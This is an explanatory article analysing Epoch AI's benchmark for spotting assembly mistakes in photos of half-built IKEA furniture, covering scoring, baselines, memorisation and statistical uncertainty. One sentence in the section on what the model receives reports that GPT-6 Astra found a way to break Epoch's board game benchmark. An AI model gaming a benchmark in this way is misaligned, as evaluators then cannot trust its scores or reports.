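# Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark: can AI models find mistakes in half-built IKEA furniture?

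## What the benchmark asks and where it came from

The Furniture Assembly Benchmark (FAB) tests whether AI models can find mistakes in half-built IKEA furniture. A model receives a photo of a partly assembled piece and IKEA's manual for it. It has to say whether the build so far is correct and, if it isn't, where the mistake is. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks the progress of AI, published the test on September 23, 2026. The set has 60 photos from three furniture builds, according to Epoch AI's *Aiden Ament*, the staff page of one of the two researchers behind it. In ten months the best score rose from 28% to 80%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the 80% score, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

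The model's task is like that of a friend who gets a picture of a crooked shelf unit and the question "did I do this right?" It never has to plan a build or tell anyone what to do next, and no robot takes part. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as a test of visual and spatial reasoning, which means working out from pictures how solid objects are shaped, which way they face and how they join. Some press coverage made broader claims, such as Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026), a Greek news report that presented the benchmark as a measure of how intelligent AI models really are. The results should be judged against Epoch AI's much narrower description.

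### Epoch AI and its benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, given to every model so that scores from different months can be compared. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, using the same settings for every model, and collects results for others from official leaderboards and primary sources. Benchmarks are only part of the group's work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists the furniture result alongside studies of falling AI prices, the revenue of Chinese AI companies and chip smuggling through Malaysia.

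Before September 2026, readers who had heard of Epoch mostly knew it for mathematics, and Pastor (2026) introduced it to a Spanish audience that way in *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*. A test about bookcases seems trivial next to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, which includes problems that human mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

The reasoning behind the benchmark appears in a newsletter from four months earlier, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). For years, reasoning benchmarks posed tasks in text, made the answers easy to grade, and used problems that human experts could solve within hours and AI couldn't. By May 2026 this approach had stopped working. The newsletter's example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models now score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The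 newsletter proposes giving up at least one of the three features, and text is an obvious candidate. It reports an impression, admittedly hard to pin down, that AI reasons less well about images and space than about text. A visual test could therefore be difficult while staying short and easy to grade. It could also be cheap to make, since one person could build it in a week and have fun doing it.

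FAB follows that advice closely, but easily graded questions are seldom the ones users most want answered. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) name the preference for gradable tasks as one reason benchmark scores run ahead of AI's effect on the economy. They also point out that test makers often set the difficulty to suit current AI, without reference to human performance, and that developers sometimes train their models to the test. Whether a panel is on backwards has a definite answer, but a set of photos can only partly settle whether a model would be useful to someone assembling furniture.

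### From photo to answer

The benchmark requires a vision-language model, which accepts images and text as input and answers in text. Such a system is built around a language model, which works on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must also be converted into a sequence of vectors before the language model can process it.

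AI companies disclose little about how their newest models process images, but openly documented models work roughly as follows. Software cuts the image into small square patches, say 16 pixels on a side. Each of a patch's 256 pixels has a value for red, green and blue, so the patch consists of 768 numbers. A transformation learned in training turns these numbers into a vector and adds information about the patch's position in the image. Further layers of the network combine information from different patches, so that the vector for a strip of white pixels can represent that the strip is the front edge of a shelf. A final conversion puts the patch vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The photo, the manual pages and the question then form one long sequence, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence.

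The manual is processed the same way as the photo. A wordless manual has hardly any text to extract, so the model receives an arrow for flipping a board over as a few patches of black lines on white.

Small details can be lost in this process. If a two-metre-tall bookcase is 1,000 pixels tall in a photo, each pixel covers two millimetres, so a five-millimetre screw hole is only two or three pixels wide, a tiny share of a single patch. Many systems also shrink large images before cutting them into patches. If the hole leaves almost no trace in the patch's vector, the model may answer wrongly however well it reasons about furniture.

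Judging depth is another difficulty. A model has to use perspective, shadow and overlap in a flat photo to infer which of two boards is in front, then compare the result with a drawing that shows the object from another angle and without surface texture. gen-ai.news similarly attributes the task's difficulty to having to recover a three-dimensional structure from a two-dimensional image, check it against the correct one and pinpoint where they differ.

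Many current models also reason before they answer, writing out intermediate steps that sometimes run to thousands of words. Developers train them to do this largely by rewarding attempts that end in correct answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so writing more steps lets it use more computation on a hard question and keep track of partial results. Given a furniture photo, a model might list the visible parts, find the manual step that matches the state of the build, and then check the joints one at a time.

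OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Because the index covers so many benchmarks, the faster rise is only weak evidence about furniture assembly. Long reasoning may also help less here than in mathematics, where a written problem gives the model all the information it needs. If a model mistakes the back edge of a panel for the front edge in a photo, careful reasoning from that mistake will lead to a false conclusion. Some systems can crop and enlarge part of an image while reasoning and process it again, which helps if the photo shows the detail.

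### What a wordless manual demands

IKEA's manuals rely on drawings so that one booklet can serve buyers in any language. Even for simple furniture, those drawings contain a lot of information. *This Website Ranks IKEA Products by How Difficult They Are to Assemble* (Hawking, 2026) reports that the basic BILLY bookcase has 48 parts and 13 steps. The website, the IKEA Complexity Index, multiplies the two numbers to get a difficulty score of 624, and it does the same for more than 21,000 other products. Hawking suspects that the formula needs some work. It certainly leaves out a lot of what makes assembly hard, since two side panels that are mirror images of each other are more trouble than forty identical pegs.

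A person or model reading the manual first has to match the drawings to the physical parts. The drawings are outlines with no wood grain and little colour, and their scale may change from one page to the next. A shelf and a base panel can have nearly the same outline and differ only in their holes. The screw that fits may be only a few millimetres longer or shorter than one that doesn't.

The reader also has to keep track of orientation. A typical build starts with a panel flat on the floor, adds the others to it, and tips it all upright later. The drawings may switch to a view from the back, which swaps left and right. The booklet has no written warning of these changes, only an arrow or a drawing from a new angle. Someone who loses track can follow every later step correctly and still end up with a mirrored joint.

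The cues that settle such questions are often tiny. Many boards have a finished edge that should face the room and a raw edge that should face the wall. The only sign of which end of a panel goes up may be a row of holes slightly nearer one end than the other. People often miss these cues and tend to discover the mistake several steps later, when a shelf won't sit level or there is no hole where a screw should go.

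Half-built furniture is more complicated to check than a finished piece because some parts are supposed to be missing. A bookcase's missing back panel, for example, is a mistake only after the step that attaches it. A checker therefore has to know how far the build has got to tell an unfinished joint from a wrong one, and it has to judge this from a photo in which boards may hide some of the fasteners.

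Researchers were working on linking IKEA's drawings to real objects well before FAB. *IKEA Manuals at Work*, a 2024 paper, introduced a dataset of manuals, 3D models of the furniture parts and assembly videos from the internet. Its main contribution is dense annotations linking the three, so that a part in a drawing can be matched to where and when it appears in a video. People make these connections almost without noticing as they build, but they were hard enough for machines to require a dedicated dataset.

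### From playing the robot to finding mistakes

FAB began at a company gathering where Epoch's staff were looking for an experiment that would show what AI could do. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, told the story to *Fast Company*, and Ethnos retold it. The staff first acted as the AI's "robot", asking the model what to do and following its instructions almost to the letter, often with chaotic results.

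Suppose a model tells a person to attach the long panel to the base. A cooperative person looks at the holes, turns the panel the right way round and doesn't notice that the instruction was incomplete. Someone playing a robot may pick the wrong edge, and then the model's next instruction no longer matches the furniture. This makes for an awkward test, because the outcome depends partly on how literally the person chooses to follow instructions. An early mistake can also spoil everything after it, so the final result is a poor measure of how many instructions were bad. And each new model needs a new build, with people to carry it out.

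Burnham's colleague Aiden Ament came up with the idea that replaced it, which was to have people build the furniture and ask the AI to find the mistakes. Burnham told *Fast Company* that he liked this version better. Ament had previously built security software at a startup, focusing on anomaly detection, which also involves spotting what doesn't belong. He and Burnham wrote the September report together.

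In May 2026, Epoch AI described another test from a team offsite, which may have been the one where the robot trial took place. Staff ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out all the parts and labeled each with a number. They then gave AI models the manual and asked in which step each part is first used. The top models scored around 40%. Epoch had no proper human comparison, but in a few informal tries people completed the task in well under half an hour.

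That version is easy to grade because every part has one correct step number, but it tests only whether a model can match drawings to objects. The parts lie separately on the floor, so none can be upside down or back to front relative to another, and a model could get full marks without working out how two boards meet. Photos of a half-built piece also test joints and orientation. Because the photos don't change between tests, Epoch could test a model from November 2025 and one from the following September on the same furniture.

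## How the test is built and scored

The test has 60 photos of three builds, an average of 20 per piece of furniture. According to gen-ai.news, the model judges from a single photo, so each photo is one item. If every item counts equally, GPT-6 Astra's score of 80% is 48 correct answers out of 60, and the November 2025 score of 28% is about 17.

Items from the same build share a manual and a set of parts, and they may also share a mistake. If the builder fits a panel backwards at step 4 and carries on to step 9, the panel is backwards in every photo from step 4 onwards. A model can then gain or lose several points depending on whether it recognises that one mistake. Luck therefore affects the score more than it would with 60 unrelated pieces of furniture.

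### How many of the builds contain a mistake

It is unclear whether every photo shows a mistake. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a short Chinese news item, describes all 60 as photos of furniture deliberately assembled wrongly. But the item is labelled as AI-written, and the benchmark's question allows for a correct build, which would be odd if every build were wrong. gen-ai.news and Ethnos both write of models finding mistakes, which could describe either a wholly faulty set or a mixed one.

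A set that mixes correct and faulty builds would have been easy to make, since anyone who photographs a build step by step gets correct photos up to the first mistake and can get more by undoing it. It would also be a better test, because a model that reported a mistake in every build would lose marks. However, the low score of November 2025 is some evidence that most or all of the builds are faulty, for a reason explained in the arithmetic below.

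DoNews' claim that the mistakes are deliberate is easier to believe, because the builder then knows which panel went in backwards. Someone would have to find accidental mistakes, and any they missed would be recorded in the answer key as correct builds. The key can still be wrong when mistakes are planted. A builder who reverses one shelf on purpose may also use the wrong screws by accident, and a model that reports only the screws would be marked wrong despite finding a real mistake. If this happened in three photos, a perfect model's score would be limited to 95%.

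Researchers also have to invent the mistakes they plant, and they may prefer ones that show up clearly in a photo, which could make the test easier than checking a real customer's work. gen-ai.news gives two examples, a bracket facing the wrong way and a panel inserted out of sequence, though these may be illustrations and not actual test items. A photo can show the bracket, but it can't show the order in which someone fitted two panels unless the one that went in early now blocks something else.

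### What the model receives

Neither gen-ai.news nor DoNews names the three products, quotes the prompt, or lists the manual pages and tools available to the model. Epoch itself has found that scores depend heavily on how the tester runs a benchmark, and that testers rarely disclose many of the relevant settings, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. These settings include the prompt, the scaffold (the software around the model that can give it tools or extra attempts), and how the tester gets access to the model.

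The wording of the prompt could easily change a FAB score. "Find the mistake in this build" implies that there is one, while "Is this build correct?" does not. This matters when a model can't tell, for example, whether a dark strip along a shelf shows a mistake. Reporting the strip makes sense if the model has the information that nine builds in ten are faulty, but may not if it assumes that most are fine.

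The task also depends on which manual pages the model is given. If it gets the whole booklet, it has to work out which step the photo matches. Giving it only the drawings up to the current step removes that work, which is a good part of the difficulty.

A model might also use tools to enlarge parts of the photo or search the internet for pictures of the finished product. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of a score reported with its setup. It reports 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, on a benchmark in which models explore unfamiliar, game-like environments. That score was obtained with a particular harness, the software that passes messages between the test and the model. The harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between requests and condenses long conversations. A question about one photo needs little of this, since the model can answer in a single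 exchange.

A single exchange also gives a model far fewer ways to get around the test, because the model only looks at a photo and writes an answer. This assumes that none of its tools can reach the answer key. In Epoch's October newsletter, Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break the group's board game benchmark.

Testers also set how long the model may reason. DoNews reports a median reasoning time of about three minutes for GPT-6 Astra. A 30-second limit might well have lowered its score on the same photos.

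### A worked example

The following item is invented, but it has the form that the benchmark's description implies.

A low bookcase has two side panels, a base, a top and one fixed shelf. White foil covers the front edge of every board, and the back edges are bare brown chipboard. The drawing for step 6 shows the bookcase lying on its back while a pair of hands lowers the shelf between the sides. A magnified circle shows the white edge of the shelf facing up, level with the front edges of the side panels. The back panel doesn't appear until step 9.

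The builder fits the shelf back to front, stops after step 6 and takes a photo from above. The edges of the sides, base and top are white, and a brown strip runs across the middle.

To answer correctly, a model first has to work out how far the build has got. The shelf is in place but the back panel isn't, so the photo belongs somewhere between steps 6 and 8, and the state of the other parts narrows it to step 6. The model then has to compare each joint with the drawings up to that step. If the bookcase is 106 centimetres tall and spans 1,000 pixels in the photo, the edge of an 18-millimetre shelf is about 17 pixels thick. This is roughly the height of one image patch in the kind of system described earlier, so the colour should survive the processing. The model still has to relate the brown strip in the photo to the white edge in the magnified circle.

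A passing answer would be "The shelf from step 6 is back to front, with its bare edge facing the front of the bookcase." The answer "correct so far" fails because the model missed the error.

The answer "There is a mistake: the back panel is missing" fails because it names the wrong mistake. The build does contain a mistake, but the back panel isn't due for another three steps. If the test asked only for a yes or no, this answer would earn a point. Asking for the location stops a model from scoring well by reporting mistakes it hasn't found.

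An answer like "something is wrong with the shelf" is harder to mark because it names the right part without explaining the fault, so the marking rule must specify whether that is enough. The bookcase has five boards, so a model that picked one at random would be right 20% of the time. If the answer must also state whether the board is back to front, upside down or in the wrong position, there are 15 combinations, and a random guess is right about 7% of the time. A strict rule therefore gives a more informative score, but a person or another AI model must compare each written answer with the key, and either can be too generous. Multiple-choice questions, which some other assembly tests use, avoid that judgement but give the model a list of possible answers.

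If the same bookcase has its shelf the right way round, the answer "correct so far" passes, and "the back panel is missing" is a false alarm. Two photos that differ only in this shelf would make an especially good pair of items, because a model that always accepts builds, or always reports a mistake, can get only one of the two right.

### Three abilities in one score

The example involves three abilities: accepting correct builds, detecting errors and locating them. Assume that a model earns one point for accepting a correct build, one point for locating the mistake in a faulty build, and nothing otherwise. Its score is then

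score = (1 − f) × a + f × d × l

Here f is the share of builds that are faulty, and a is the share of correct builds that the model accepts. d is the share of faulty builds in which the model detects an error, and l is the share of those detected errors that it also locates. The formula multiplies d and l because the model must both detect and locate the error to earn a point on a faulty build. A model that detects 90% of errors and locates 80% of those gets 72% of the faulty builds right.

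Quite different models can get the same score. Each row of this table describes an imaginary model that gets 48 of the 60 items right.

| Faulty builds | Correct builds accepted (a) | Errors detected (d) | Detected errors located (l) | Points from correct + faulty builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 30 + 18 |
| 30 of 60 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 18 + 30 |
| 30 of 60 | 90% | 100% | 70% | 27 + 21 |
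| 48 of 60 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 + 48 |
| 60 of 60 | none to accept | 100% | 80% | 0 + 48 |
| 60 of 60 | none to accept | 80% | 100% | 0 + 48 |

The model in the top row never rejects a correct build, but it misses four mistakes in ten. The one below it catches every mistake but rejects four correct builds in ten, which could lead someone to take apart a shelf they had built correctly. With 48 faulty builds, a model could reach 80% while rejecting every correct one.

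The press description of GPT-6 Astra as identifying mistakes about 80% of the time is therefore sure to be accurate only if every build is faulty. With 30 faulty builds, the share of mistakes that it detects and locates could be anything from 60% to 100%. With only 15, the share could be as low as 20%, since accepting all 45 correct builds and locating three mistakes also gives 48 points. Separate figures for a, d and l would remove the ambiguity.

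Partial credit would further weaken the link between a model's score and the share of errors it locates. Suppose every build is faulty and a model earns half a point for detecting an error it can't locate. A model that detects every error and locates 60% of them would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, again 80%.

### What always answering "correctly built" would score

A score means little without a baseline, the result of a simple strategy that takes no skill. The obvious strategy is to ignore the photo and always answer "correctly built". This accepts every correct build and detects no faulty ones, so a is 1, d is 0 and the score is 1 − f. That is 50% if half the builds are faulty, 25% if three quarters are, and 0% if all are.

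The leading model of November 2025 scored 28%, or 17 points, but it may not have beaten this baseline, because the number of faulty builds is unsettled. The baseline gets one point for each correct build, so the model beat it only if the set has at most 16 correct builds and at least 44 faulty ones. If the set is evenly split, the baseline would score 30 points without looking at a photo.

That could happen, because a model that looks for mistakes may find one in nearly every picture. On an even split, it would have to reject at least 13 of the 30 correct builds to finish with 17 points. But that would be an odd result for the best model of its time, because any rival more inclined to answer "correct" would have overtaken it. The 28% score is therefore modest evidence that the set is mostly or wholly faulty, which gives DoNews' description some support. It is only modest because weak models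 sometimes score below a trivial strategy.

If all 60 builds are faulty, the baseline falls to zero, but a model can still score points with little skill by naming the same likely mistake every time. A reversed panel, for example, is a reasonable guess for any flat-pack furniture. If one particular reversed panel appears in six photos, a model that always names it scores 10%. Compared with that, a score of 28% would show some ability to read the photos, but less than it first appears to.

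GPT-6 Astra's 80% is much more likely to beat the score from answering "correct" every time. It does so if at least 13 of the 60 builds contain a mistake, and a test about finding mistakes is very unlikely to have fewer.

### Whether models could know the answers from training

IKEA publishes its manuals online, and *IKEA Manuals at Work* uses assembly videos found there. Companies that train AI models can find both, so a model may know how a popular bookcase fits together before it receives the manual.

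This knowledge changes what an item tests, because a model that remembers the finished bookcase can compare the photo with its memory and skip the drawings, which are supposed to be half the difficulty. The model still has to work out the answers, which depend on what one particular builder did. Memory could help a great deal with a test based on only three products, especially well-known ones. A tester could make memory less useful by choosing obscure furniture.

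People built the furniture for this test, so the photos and their answer key were unlikely to be on the web before Epoch published its results on September 23, 2026. When a tester sends the photos to a company's model over the internet, the company receives them without the key. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's score. For models that finish training after September, the risk of memorisation depends on how many of the photos and answers are public.

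Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without having the test itself. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, the American college admissions exam. With 3D models of furniture parts, a programmer could generate thousands of pictures of half-built bookcases, turn a board round in some of them, and train a model on them. The program that turned the boards could also label each picture with the correct answer. The model would get better at judging furniture photos, but perhaps not at anything else.

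Two experiments would help show whether models are reading the manual or relying on memory. One is to run the test without the manual. If the score barely drops, the models are relying on memory or on a general sense of what furniture looks like. For example, a brown edge at the front of a white bookcase looks wrong to almost anyone. The other is to alter the manual so that the correct build differs from the product in the shops. In the worked example, the tester could redraw the magnified circle to show the brown edge facing the front. A model that reads the manual would then accept the build it had rejected, while one that relies on memory would still call it a mistake.

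### How people would do

gen-ai.news and DoNews give no human score for FAB. Ethnos notes that no model got everything right, but people might not either. ARC-AGI-3 shows what a human comparison adds: ARC Prize could report that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of the levels. The 80% on furniture has no such reference point in the coverage.

A human baseline would take little effort to collect. At three minutes an item, roughly what GPT-6 Astra needs, a volunteer could finish all 60 in about three hours. The volunteers shouldn't include anyone who built the furniture, and ideally some would have much more assembly experience than others. They would have to work from the same single photo as the model, without inspecting the furniture in person.

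Human answers would also help check the photos. If several careful people miss the same mistake, the photos may not show it, and better reasoning wouldn't help a model find it. GPT-6 Astra got about 12 items wrong. If people scored 98%, an attentive person could get most of those 12 right. At 82%, people would be only about as good as the model already is, and better photos might raise scores more than a better model would.

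## The rise from 28% to 80%

Between November 2025 and September 2026, the best result on the furniture test rose from about 17 correct answers to 48. DoNews describes the improvement as nearly threefold, which fits the 2.8-fold rise in correct answers. Wrong answers fell by a larger factor, 3.6, from 43 to 12. The drop in wrong answers probably matters more to anyone who wants to rely on a model's verdict.

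### Which models, and when

Neither gen-ai.news nor DoNews names the model that scored 28%. It may have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which all came out in November 2025, or an older model that did better on this task. The two outlets also don't give scores for models released between November 2025 and September 2026, so it is unclear whether the best score rose steadily, by about five points a month, or stayed near 30% until one release more than doubled it.

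gen-ai.news writes of what the best available model could manage in November 2025, as if someone had tested it then. That is unlikely. In May 2026 Epoch AI was still recommending visual tests as a promising idea, with its trial of numbered furniture parts as the example. Epoch most likely ran the older model in 2026, on the same photos as GPT-6 Astra, so the ten months separate the models' releases and not the tests.

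Testing both models in the same year also makes it easier to keep the marking rule the same. But AI companies update and withdraw their older models, so a model that Epoch ran in the summer of 2026 may differ slightly from the one customers used the previous November. Many companies reduce this risk by offering dated versions that don't change.

GPT-6 Astra may no longer hold the record. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong (2026) tested alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But Hong used real work tasks from Epoch, so the result doesn't show whether either model would beat 80% on furniture. Google's Gemini 4 might also beat 80%.

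### How much of the rise could be luck

A score from 60 photos is only an estimate of a model's true success rate, the share it would get right given an endless supply of similar photos. If the builders had photographed other moments or planted other mistakes, GPT-6 Astra might have got 45 or 51 right. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the score.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, in effect tries out every possible true rate. If the true rate is r, scores on n photos scatter around r with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of r, so the interval keeps every r that is at most that far from the observed score. Take a true rate of 68%. With 60 photos the standard deviation is 6 points, which puts an observed score of 80% right at the limit. Much lower rates don't fit. The upper limit,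 found the same way, is 88%. One formula gives both ends:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score, n is 60 and z is 1.96. The table applies the formula to the two published scores and two invented ones, assuming that Epoch scored each photo once.

| Correct answers out of 60 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (leader of November 2025) | 28% | 18.5% to 40.8% |
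| 45 (invented) | 75% | 62.8% to 84.2% |
| 48 (GPT-6 Astra) | 80% | 68.2% to 88.2% |
| 54 (invented) | 90% | 79.9% to 95.3% |

The intervals for the two real scores are far apart. Combining them gives a range of about 35 to 64 points for the true rise, assuming the two sets of answers are unrelated. Even a 35-point rise would be a big improvement for ten months.

These intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the photos as independent, but they come from only three builds. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of photos by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photos per build. The correlation ρ is 0 if success on one photo is unrelated to success on the others from the same build, and 1 if a model always gets a whole build right or wrong. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor with 20 photos per build is 2.9, and the 60 photos are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. GPT-6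 Astra's interval then widens to 59% to 92% and the older model's to 14% to 50%, which still don't overlap.

A much higher correlation between photos would make the confidence intervals overlap. But both models judged the same photos, so a build that happened to be easy was easy for both, and comparing the models photo by photo accounts for this. GPT-6 Astra got 12 photos wrong, so the older model can have done better on at most those 12. In that extreme case, GPT-6 Astra alone was right on 43 photos and the older model alone on 12. If the models were equally good, each of those 55 photos would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. This calculation again treats the photos as independent, but the conclusion would hold even if such a split were many times more likely.

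### Telling close models apart

A model that scored 75% would be only three photos behind GPT-6 Astra, and the two intervals in the table mostly overlap. Judging by total scores alone, a model would have to trail GPT-6 Astra by about ten photos, or nearly 17 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap. The order of the top models on this benchmark could therefore easily be wrong.

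Comparing two models photo by photo can help distinguish them when their scores are closer. For example, model A might get 48 photos right (80%) and model B 42 (70%). If B's 42 are all among A's 48, the models differ on six photos, and A is right on all six. Two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. But if A alone is right on 12 photos and B alone on six, the scores are still 80% and 70%, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time.

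Such a comparison requires each model's result on each photo. Epoch AI publishes logs for many of the benchmarks it runs, showing every exchange with the model and how each answer was scored. It restricts the logs for some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, where they cover only ten public questions.

Averaging repeated runs reduces another source of luck. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may find a reversed shelf in one run and miss it in the next. A model that always gets 40 of the 60 photos right, always gets four wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 16 would average 48 correct answers. A single run would typically land anywhere from 44 to 52, or 73% to 87%, while the average of four runs would typically fall between 46 and 50. Repetition doesn't reduce the luck in the choice of photos, however, because every run uses the same three pieces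 of furniture.

Each published score is consistent with a single run, since 17 out of 60 rounds to 28% and 48 out of 60 is exactly 80%. This is weak evidence, because about three in five whole percentages match some number of photos out of 60, so two scores would both match by chance around a third of the time.

If Epoch ran each model only once, the top score is probably a little higher than that model's true average. Suppose five models all average 76% on these photos and vary from run to run as much as the imaginary model above. The best of their five single runs would usually score near 80%, and luck alone would decide which model came first. The same effect would have raised the 28%, so it barely changes the size of the rise. But it makes it less certain that GPT-6 Astra was better than the runner-up.

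Epoch AI's page for its board game benchmark, Earthborne Rangers, shows 90% confidence intervals for models that it ran several times. A lower confidence level gives a narrower interval from the same data, so comparing intervals from different places requires checking the level first. At 90%, GPT-6 Astra's furniture interval would run from 70% to 87%, slightly narrower than the one in the table.

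### What the set-up can change

Statistical intervals leave out the effect of the prompt, the surrounding software and the other settings that the tester chooses.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, shows how large the effect can be. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another, in which the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning available. This matters in a long game. ARC Prize observed the model writing down the game's rules in a compact notation of its own and planning from them, and if it loses those notes, it has to work out the rules again. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% in its summary of results and describes the benchmark as saturated.

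Set-up almost certainly affects the furniture test less than it affects ARC-AGI-3, because a question about one photo needs no notes from earlier turns. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are 37 points apart, and an effect that large could account for most of the 52-point rise on the furniture test.

Reasoning effort is more likely to cause problems. More reasoning may give the model time to check the last few joints in a hard photo, though on an easy one it may only repeat a conclusion the model has already reached. A limit on reasoning can also cut the model off before it answers. If that happens on six photos, the score drops by up to ten points for a reason that has little to do with how well the model spots assembly mistakes.

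Image size also affects scores. If one company's system shrinks photos to half the width that another's accepts, each screw hole is half as wide when the model receives it. The two models then work from different pictures, even if the tester sends both the same file with identical settings. The first company also shrinks its customers' photos, so a lower score is a fair measure of its product, though perhaps not of the model's ability to reason about space.

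Giving every model the same settings is cheaper than finding the best settings for each one, and it leaves less room for favouritism. It may still favour newer models if the tester designed the prompt by trying it on them. A prompt tuned for the November 2025 leader might have raised its 28% somewhat, but is unlikely to have closed much of the 52-point gap to 80%. A change of prompt could well reverse the order of two models at 76% and 80%.

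### Three minutes a photo

DoNews reports that GPT-6 Astra's median reasoning time was about three minutes, and that it was the fastest model. The item is AI-written, so both claims need some caution. "Fastest" probably refers only to the leading reasoning models in Epoch's comparison, since small models that don't reason first can answer a question about a photo in seconds.

Half of the answers took less than the median of three minutes and half took more, possibly much more. A model might spend one minute on a simple photo and fifteen on a build where several boards hide each other, and the median would be the same as if its slowest answer had taken four minutes.

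The time also depends on how fast the system produces tokens. In three minutes, a system that produces 100 tokens a second writes 18,000, twice as many as one that produces 50 a second. The difference could come from faster chips or fewer customers that day. Token counts would measure the amount of reasoning separately from speed, and Epoch's published logs for other benchmarks include them.

If DoNews is right, GPT-6 Astra was both more accurate and faster than its rivals, so its lead didn't come from taking longer to answer, which is a common way to raise a score. According to gen-ai.news, Epoch notes that three minutes is still too slow for live help during a build.

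### How far behind Kimi K3 is

DoNews also puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about seven months behind the international frontier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag indicates roughly how long a new ability is available only through the companies that control the best models.

You can read a lag off a chart with models' release dates on the horizontal axis and their scores on the vertical one. The frontier is a line through the models that set a new record when they came out. It rises in steps, because the record stays flat until a better model arrives. A horizontal line drawn left from a model that is behind meets the frontier at the date when the record first reached that model's score. The lag is the time between that date and the model's release.

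DoNews doesn't give Kimi K3's score, so this example uses a hypothetical one. If the top score rose steadily from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, it gained 5.2 points a month and was about 44% in February. A score of 44% would therefore put Kimi K3 where the frontier was seven months before September.

Its score would be uncertain too. The closest possible score to 44% is 26 correct answers out of 60, for which the interval runs from 32% to 56%. The line passes those values in late November and mid-April, so the lag could be anywhere from about four and a half to nine months, even if the frontier were known exactly.

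The lag estimate is even less precise because the record rises in jumps. Suppose one release in February raised the record from 35% to 60%. Any score above 35% and up to 60% would then give the same seven-month lag, so a model could gain 20 points without reducing its lag. The estimate also depends on the end date. DoNews writes that Kimi K3 is "currently" behind, which suggests counting back from September. Counting from the model's release would give a shorter lag, because the frontier kept advancing after Kimi K3 came out.

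Seven months is also a common estimate of the general gap between American and Chinese models. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead in capabilities at about that and attributes it to a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. If Kimi K3 is seven months behind on furniture and Chinese models are seven months behind in general, the furniture result doesn't indicate a special weakness with images, which fits poorly with DoNews' other remark that visual reasoning remains a weak point. Alternatively, DoNews' software may have attached a general figure to a story about furniture.

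Open-weight models are also harder to test fairly. Several companies may offer the same model, each with its own software, and some compress the parameters to save money. A tester who picks a poor provider will overestimate how far the model lags.

### Furniture and general progress

Models improved at many things in those ten months, so the rise may not mean they improved unusually fast at furniture. The ECI is a natural comparison because it draws on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stewart reported in October that its upward trend "continues unabated".

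The index relies on a method from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The curve is S-shaped, so the same gain in ability raises the score more in the middle of the range than near either end. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can search for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together.

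This formula can be applied to the furniture scores by assuming that the two furniture leaders also led the ECI and that the index kept rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year, or nearly 12 in ten months. Going from 17 correct answers to 48 then requires a slope of about 0.2 and a benchmark difficulty almost five points above the ability of the November 2025 leader. With these values, steady general progress is enough to produce the whole 52-point rise. Another ten months at the same pace would take the best score from 80% to about 98%, a gain of only 18 points, because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%.

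This shows only that the rise could be ordinary. Two scores will always fit a curve with two adjustable numbers, so the fit can't show whether furniture ability grew faster than the rest. To test that, Epoch would have to plot many models' furniture scores against their ECI scores, as it does for Earthborne Rangers, where a model above the trend line plays better than its general ability implies. If GPT-6 Astra were well above the furniture trend line, and the models of late 2025 were on or below it, visual reasoning would have been catching up. Epoch's May newsletter gives some reason to expect this, since it describes visual and spatial reasoning as still growing rapidly.

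Detecting a sudden acceleration would take even more data. The Rosetta Stone work looks for a single date when progress speeds up, but notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. Even this simple method needs several scores on each side of the date.

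## Tests with assembly videos and diagrams

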